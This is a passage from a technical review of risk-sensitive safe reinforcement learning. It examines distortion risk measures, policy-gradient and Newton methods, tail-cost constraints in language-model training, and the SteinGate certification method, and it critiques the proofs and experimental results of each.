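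These results require g to have bounded first and second derivatives. That excludes √u, whose slope is infinite at zero, and CVaR, which has a kink at α. One permitted substitute for √u is (√(1 + ru) − 1) / (√(1 + r) − 1), which gives the rare-disaster policy a score of 42.0 when r = 100.

The same two researchers offer an alternative in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures* (2022). The algorithm nudges the policy's parameters forward and backward along random directions, estimates the risk at each point and uses the differences to estimate the gradient. It works for any sufficiently smooth risk measure and has the same 1/√N rate, but each update needs fresh episodes from every nudged policy unless the agent reweights old data.

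### A Newton method, and a trap with signs

A policy with zero gradient may be a saddle point, where some directions still lead to improvement. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, avoid such points by also estimating the matrix of second derivatives:

∇²ρ_g = ∫₀^∞ [ g″(S) ∇S ∇Sᵀ + g′(S) ∇²S ] dc

Each update optimises a quadratic approximation to the objective, with a penalty on the cube of the step length to prevent large jumps.

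The Newton method needs about 1/ε^3.5 episodes to reduce the expected length of the gradient to the order of ε. Measured the same way, the 2021 method's bound is 1/ε⁶ episodes. The paper lists 1/ε² for the 2021 method, but that figure counts updates instead of episodes, and its ε limits the squared length of the gradient.

The methods in both papers maximise reward, and the distortions the papers list are mostly concave. A concave g inflates the chance of high values, which makes an agent risk-averse about costs but risk-seeking about rewards. In a cliff-walking test, Pachal and colleagues maximised a measure of spread with g(u) = u − u², which isn't increasing and so falls outside the definition above. The average return was better than the risk-neutral Newton method's (−13.6 against −16.0), but the worst return was much lower (−123 against −24). Replacing a concave g(u) with 1 − g(1 − u),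 which is convex, makes a reward-maximising agent risk-averse.

### Results on Safety Gym

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, tested a risk-averse distortion on deep networks. Their objective depends on the distribution of whole-episode rewards, reweighted with a function that Wang introduced for pricing insurance:

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

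Here p is the probability of a reward at or below a given level, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At η = 0.5, the worst 5% of episodes get a weight of 12.6%.

They used six Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple robot or a car had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among obstacles. They ran each method with five random seeds. In the first set of tests, every adverse event subtracted a fixed amount from the reward. On five tasks, the agent with η = 0.5 earned more total reward at a lower cost than the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO. On the sixth, it needed η = 0.25 to do so. Part of the advantage over PPO may come from the agent's different clipping rule, which the researchers found worked better in general.

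In the second set, a Lagrange multiplier held average cost to half that of an agent that ignored costs. The risk-averse agent earned more reward than two other Lagrange-multiplier methods and FOCOPS on all six tasks, at the same cost. However, the limit applied only to average cost, so these results don't show that the agent avoided rare, very costly episodes.

Markowitz and colleagues suggest that extra weight on bad episodes helps exploration by keeping the policy more random, and that it also directs learning to situations the agent handles badly. Exploration can't be the whole explanation, since FOCOPS kept its policies more random and still earned less.

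Their algorithm also doesn't follow the exact gradient of the distorted objective. It multiplies each episode's reward by a weight based on its rank and drops all terms that combine one episode's reward with another's actions. The proof that these terms average to zero treats the episodes as independent, which they no longer are after sorting. With CVaR on costs, for example, the correct gradient gives an episode above the tail threshold η a penalty of (C − η)/α, whereas rank weighting gives it C/α. The method is better described as reweighting episodes by rank, and the experiments are evidence for that procedure.

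### Why a distortion at each step can go wrong

Many distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of future returns, apply the distortion separately in each state and pick the action whose remaining return has the best distorted value. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* that this procedure isn't guaranteed to optimise the distorted return of the whole episode unless the measure is essentially the mean.

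Their example, restated in costs, has two rounds. In each, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 105 and a gamble that costs 110 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The objective is CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes. In the last round, the gamble's CVaR is 110, so the agent takes the certain cost. The same comparison holds in the first round, so its total cost is 210.

Gambling twice costs 220 with probability 0.01, 110 with probability 0.18 and nothing with probability 0.81. Its CVaR is 121, far better than 210. The stepwise rule treats a loss in each round as part of the worst 10%, although only one episode in a hundred contains both losses. (The paper prints the equivalent CVaR in rewards as 7.9, but the correct value is 79.)

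Zhou and colleagues propose Trajectory Q-Learning, which evaluates each action by the distribution of the whole episode's return, given the states and actions so far. On a small grid with a CVaR objective, a standard distributional method chose squares with a small certain bonus, while Trajectory Q-Learning found the better route through squares where the bonus was usually much larger. On a car-driving task with random penalties, it did clearly better than the standard method when the penalties were large and about equally well when they were small.

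The history in this method contains past states and actions but must exclude the rewards received. A known past cost would add the same amount to the score of every action, so the agent would choose exactly as the stepwise rule does. The analysis mainly covers deterministic transitions. If the next state reveals whether a gamble has failed, the agent can infer the past cost from the history, and the original problem can return.

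State augmentation is another way to optimize concave distortions. Each CVaR in the weighted average has its own threshold, and once the thresholds are fixed, the objective is an ordinary E[h(C)] with a convex h. The agent can solve that problem by tracking accumulated cost, but it must search over a set of thresholds instead of just one, as with a single CVaR.

A designer can also choose the stepwise measure deliberately, as with nested entropic risk. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) does so because a plan that is optimal for the whole episode may no longer look optimal when the agent reaches a later state. The stepwise measure avoids this conflict but can be very cautious. In the two-round example, it assigns a score of 220, the highest possible cost, to gambling in both rounds.

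### Tail costs in language-model training

Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human preferences, uses one learned model to score how helpful a response is and another to score its harm. It maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace that limit with a comparison against a reference model. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. Their constraint is:

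∫₀¹ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The weight w(q) equals g′(1 − q), so each choice of w corresponds to a distortion risk measure. The constraint counts only the quantiles where the new model is better, so it guarantees a reduction of κ in the distorted cost only if the new model is no worse at any quantile with nonzero weight. If the steady policy were the reference, the left-hand side under √u would be 7.8 for the rare-disaster policy, which would pass with κ = 5 even though its distorted cost is 34.7 higher. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero during training.

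They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, with three seeds per method. The learned harm model classified 97% of responses as safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF, 92% with uniform weights and 88% with value-at-risk weights. The last two results varied widely between seeds. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its responses scored lower on helpfulness.

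The harm model used to score these responses had also supplied the training signal. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, an independent judge (GPT-4o-mini) rated the CVaR version better in 29% of comparisons, Safe RLHF better in 25%, and the rest as ties. This 4-point difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also uses distortion risk measures, on the grounds that most generated text is normal and the harm appears only in the tail.

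## Certifying a chosen penalty from few episodes: SteinGate

Once a designer has chosen a penalty h, the agent has to check whether E[h(C)] is below its bound, usually from the few episodes it runs between policy updates. This check gets harder as the policy becomes safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, point out that a safer policy produces fewer violations, so the agent has less data for estimating which states are safe. The resulting errors can make the policy less safe again.

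SteinGate, which Chemingui and colleagues presented at a conference in August 2026, tries to do this check with about 16 episodes per update. The designer can choose a soft threshold, an exponential or power penalty, or a survival function as h. The agent then compares its recent costs with a distribution that the designer considers safe. Earlier methods instead fitted a curve to the costs and estimated the risk from it.

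### Fitting a curve to the tail

The simplest curve is a normal distribution. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trains one neural network to predict the mean of the remaining cost and another to predict its variance. Under this distribution, CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. This gives 110 for the rare-disaster policy, whose true CVaR is 210, and 32.4 for the borderline policy, whose true CVaR is 26.

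Extreme-value theory offers a better curve for the tail. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Fitting these two numbers to the moderately high costs lets the agent estimate the chance of costs higher than any it has seen. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) estimates CVaR in this way. In simulations that included hedging financial options, it could outperform methods that used only the observed costs, which did badly when tail observations were scarce. However, it estimates gradients from finite differences, which limits it to policies with few parameters.

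Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. Their algorithm, EVO, uses the average cost as its threshold and fits the Pareto curve to the episodes above it. It then requires:

E[C] + (a high quantile of the excess) ≤ d

In effect, EVO lowers the limit on average cost by the estimated excess. Suppose 40% of episodes cost more than average, and their excesses are exponentially distributed (the case where ξ approaches zero) with a mean of 8. Then only 5% of all episodes exceed the average by more than 8 × log(0.40/0.05) = 16.6, so with a limit of 25 the average cost may be at most 8.4.

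Two features of EVO weaken its link to the theory. First, the Pareto approximation holds for a high threshold, and the average is usually not a high one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together. Second, EVO reuses episodes from earlier policies, multiplying each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. If that ratio is 0.5, a past cost of 210 enters the fit as 105. This correction works for estimating an average, but to fit a tail, the agent should keep the cost at 210 and give it half the weight.

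### A test against a reference distribution

Chemingui and colleagues don't fit the tail at all. Let q be the distribution of costs under the current policy and p the safe reference distribution. Their certificate has the form:

E_q[h(C)] ≤ E_p[h(C)] + λ × (distance of q from p)

The designer can calculate the first term on the right in advance. The second term requires a distance that the agent can estimate from sampled costs, without a formula for q. Here λ converts that distance into a possible increase in risk. It never weighs cost against reward, as a Lagrange multiplier does.

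The distance comes from an identity that Charles Stein introduced in 1972. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that p is a smooth density on that interval. The score of p is the slope of its logarithm, s(c) = p′(c)/p(c). (This is not the score used in the likelihood-ratio method.) Take any smooth function f for which f(c)p(c) falls to zero at both ends of the interval. The derivative of f(c)p(c) then integrates to zero, and expanding that derivative gives:

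E_p[ f′(C) + s(C) f(C) ] = 0

If costs from the agent's own episodes give an average far from zero, they probably did not come from p.

SteinGate's default reference is the Beta(2, 5) distribution, whose density is proportional to c(1 − c)⁴. With a limit of 25, its most likely cost is 5 and its average cost is about 7. Its score is 1/c − 4/(1 − c). Under the reference, 1/C and 4/(1 − C) both average 6, so the score averages zero, as the identity requires when f = 1. The steady policy always has a cost of 0.8 on this scale, so its average score is −18.75.

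A single function f cannot always distinguish a policy's costs from the reference's. With f = 1, a policy whose cost is always 5 also gives an average of zero, even though the reference's costs vary. The Stein discrepancy is therefore the largest absolute value of this average over a class of functions f, each of limited size.

### Making the discrepancy computable

Using a kernel avoids an impractical search over every f. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two costs x and y are. A common choice is exp(−(x − y)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the kernel's width. The allowed functions are weighted sums of bumps of this shape and the limits of such sums. The kernel also defines the size of each function.

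The average in Stein's identity is linear in f. In a space of functions built from a kernel, such an average equals the inner product of f with one fixed function. Its largest value over all f of size 1 is therefore the size of that fixed function. The square of this size is the squared kernelized Stein discrepancy, or KSD:

KSD² = E[ u(C, C′) ]

u(x, y) = s(x)s(y)k + s(x) ∂k/∂y + s(y) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂y

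C and C′ are the costs of two independent episodes under the current policy. The agent estimates KSD² by averaging u over all pairs of episodes in the batch, including each episode paired with itself. This estimate requires only the costs and the score of p.

To obtain the certificate, choose the f that solves:

f′(c) + s(c) f(c) = h(c) − E_p[h(C)]

Averaging both sides over the policy's costs gives E_q[h(C)] − E_p[h(C)] on the right. The left side is then at most B times the discrepancy, where B is the size of this f, so the certificate holds when λ is at least B.

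Chemingui and colleagues prove a limit on B, but they measure size by the function's largest value and its weighted slope. Under the kernel's measure of size, B could be much larger or even infinite. The proof therefore doesn't establish which λ is large enough for the KSD that the agent calculates.

### Point masses at zero and at the limit

SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the limit and clips the result at 1. Every violation then has the value 1, and many safe episodes may cost exactly 0. A smooth density can't represent these two point masses, so the reference combines a mass a₀* at 0, a mass a₁* at 1 and a smooth density, such as Beta(2, 5), in between.

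Let a₀ and a₁ be the policy's own shares of episodes at zero and at the limit, and w the share in between. The total distance is:

max(a₀* − a₀, 0) + max(a₁ − a₁*, 0) + w × (discrepancy of the costs in between)

The first two terms penalise too few zero-cost episodes and too many violations, but not deviations in the safe direction. The third penalises deviations in both directions, so a policy can fail the test because its costs are lower than the reference's in episodes that have some cost but no violation.

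The proof also requires h to be increasing and to lie between 0 and 1 on the clipped costs, so costs of 26 and 210 must receive the same penalty. Chemingui and colleagues intend this, since they treat every violation as equally catastrophic. But it removes the main reason for choosing an exponential penalty. With β = 0.1, an exponential rescaled to run from 0 at zero cost to 1 at the limit gives:

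| Policy | Rescaled exponential after clipping |
|---|---|
| Steady | 0.571 |
| Rare-disaster | 0.196 |
| Borderline | 0.637 |

Clipping moves the rare-disaster policy from last place to first.

### Switching between reward and recovery

After each batch, the agent compares the certificate with a risk budget, which is 0.10 in the experiments. If the certificate is within the budget, the agent uses the next update to try to increase reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward and uses the update to reduce cost.

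If the certificate stays above the budget for many updates, either the policy is unsafe or the reference is too strict for the task, and the certificate alone doesn't show which. Chemingui and colleagues treat both cases as unsafe and suggest relaxing the reference when recovery mode persists.

The paper also proves that an update keeps E[h(C)] within the budget if λ is large enough. The required λ is proportional to the size of the policy change divided by a lower confidence limit on the distance from the reference, so it grows as the policy becomes more like the reference. With 16 episodes and 95% confidence, the formula always gives a lower limit of zero, so no finite λ satisfies the condition. The theorem also applies to an update that constrains E[h(C)] directly and includes the accumulated cost in the state, but the experimental program does not work this way.

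### What sixteen episodes can establish

In the navigation tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, each update uses 16 episodes. The paper's concentration bound says how far the observed violation share may be from the true one:

√( log(6/δ) / 2n )

With n = 16 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.39. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 24,000 episodes.

That bound is loose, but even by an exact calculation, 16 episodes without a violation rule out only violation probabilities above 17% at 95% confidence. Ruling out 10% takes 29 such episodes. Comparing costs with a reference cannot avoid this limit unless something links ordinary costs to the chance of disaster. The rare-disaster policy produces no disaster in 44% of batches, and in those batches the agent sees 16 costs of 10, exactly as it would under a safe policy that always costs 10.

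The error in the kernel term is far larger. Its bound is proportional to the highest possible value of u, and the score of Beta(2, 5) grows without limit near both ends of the interval. The program keeps costs at least 0.00001 away from the ends, but u can still reach about 10¹¹.

### The program behind the experiments

The program differs from the certificate in several ways. It sets the kernel term's weight, λ, to 0.10, while the proposition behind the certificate requires λ to be at least 1. It calculates the reference risk from the Beta distribution alone, leaving out the point masses. The appendix also uses KSD² where the certificate requires KSD, which makes the estimate too low whenever KSD is below 1.

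The most important change is an "empirical guard". If a batch has essentially no violations and its average penalty is no higher than the reference risk, the program replaces the certificate with that average penalty. Chemingui and colleagues describe the guard as a way to reduce noise when a policy is clearly safe.

Every decision to pursue reward may come from the guard. The penalty in the program is a sigmoid with two settings, 0.5 and 0.02, that the paper doesn't define. If they are its midpoint and width on the clipped scale, the sigmoid counts costs above about 12.5, half the limit. The reference risk is then 0.11, already above the budget of 0.10, and the distance terms can only add to it. The agent could therefore pursue reward only when the guard allows it, which requires a batch of 16 episodes with no violations and roughly no more than one episode with a cost above 12.5.

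On this reading, the three example policies come out as follows:

| Policy | Average penalty | Chance that a batch permits a reward update |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rare-disaster | 0.056 | 44% |
| Borderline | 0.98 | 0 |

Only the rare-disaster policy could keep pursuing reward, and it could do so whenever a batch happened to contain no disaster.

The kernel term would probably block reward updates even if the sigmoid's settings mean something else. Pairing each episode with itself adds at least 1/(16ℓ²) on average to the estimate of KSD², even when all 16 costs come from the reference. At a weight of 0.10, this alone exceeds the budget if the kernel's width ℓ is below 0.25, and the reference's standard deviation is only 0.16. The term is also oddly large near the limit, where the reference density is almost zero. One episode with a cost of 24 adds about 3.8 to the certificate,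 or 0.6 if the program takes the square root, while an episode with a cost of 26 adds at most about 0.06 through the violation share.

### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, a simple robot and a car, respectively, must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives the share of episodes whose cost stayed within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes only. Sauté and Simmer are earlier methods that add the remaining cost budget to the state.

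| Method | PointGoal1: within limit | PointGoal1: return | CarGoal1: within limit | CarGoal1: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.258 | 19.21 | 0.257 | 22.86 |
| EVO | 0.988 | 3.68 | 0.997 | 3.23 |
| Sauté | 0.563 | 14.26 | 0.575 | 17.54 |
| Simmer | 0.858 | 12.33 | 0.698 | 15.62 |
| SteinGate | 0.987 | 9.77 | 0.998 | 12.65 |

SteinGate stayed within the limit about as often as EVO and earned 2.7 times its return on PointGoal1 and 3.9 times on CarGoal1. This comparison is the paper's strongest result. SteinGate earned about half of CPO's return, but CPO exceeded the limit in three out of four episodes. On these two tasks, SteinGate was much safer than Sauté and Simmer but earned less than both, although the paper claims that it consistently earned more than they did in episodes within the limit.

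SteinGate and EVO differed less on two tasks where the agent moves around a circle. On PointCircle1, both methods kept 99% of episodes within the limit, with returns of 46.2 for SteinGate and 44.3 for EVO. On CarCircle1, both exceeded 99%, with returns of 16.8 and 15.6.

EVO's low returns on the goal tasks conflict with its original paper, where Gao and colleagues ran the same tasks for the same number of steps and described its returns as comparable to CPO's. Chemingui and colleagues reran EVO with its public code but had to choose nine undocumented settings, using the paper's descriptions and limited trials. Different settings might narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues' summary measure is also weak evidence about return alone, because it divides average return by the violation rate plus a constant, so a very safe method can score well with a low return.

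Both papers' safety claims need some qualification. When Gao and colleagues report zero violations, they mean that the average cost stayed below the limit, which single episodes can still exceed. SteinGate claims in its abstract to reduce both the frequency and severity of violations. The paper shows average costs during training but not CVaR or the size of the worst violations, so a few episodes with very high costs could go unnoticed.

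The experiments also leave it unclear how much the Stein discrepancy contributes. SteinGate was safer than two variants of CPO that use a similar optimiser, which suggests that switching between reward and recovery helps. But the paper does not test a version that makes the same switch using only the average sigmoid penalty of each batch. If the guard determines when to switch, that version would behave almost identically to SteinGate.

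The ablations vary the cost limit, the reference and the number of episodes per batch. With limits of 25 and 40, average cost settled below the limit, while with a limit of 10 it fluctuated around it. A stricter reference, Beta(1, 10), lowered return. Batches of 8, 16 and 32 episodes all gave safe policies on CarGoal1, and the largest made the agent slightly more cautious. The guard would have the same effect, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a violation. At a violation probability of 2%, 85% of batches of 8 have none, compared with 52% of batches of 32. Changing the batch size also changed the number of policy updates, which may explain some of the difference.

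All the reported results, including the ablations, use a sigmoid for h, so the paper doesn't test the exponential, power or survival-function penalties it offers as alternatives.
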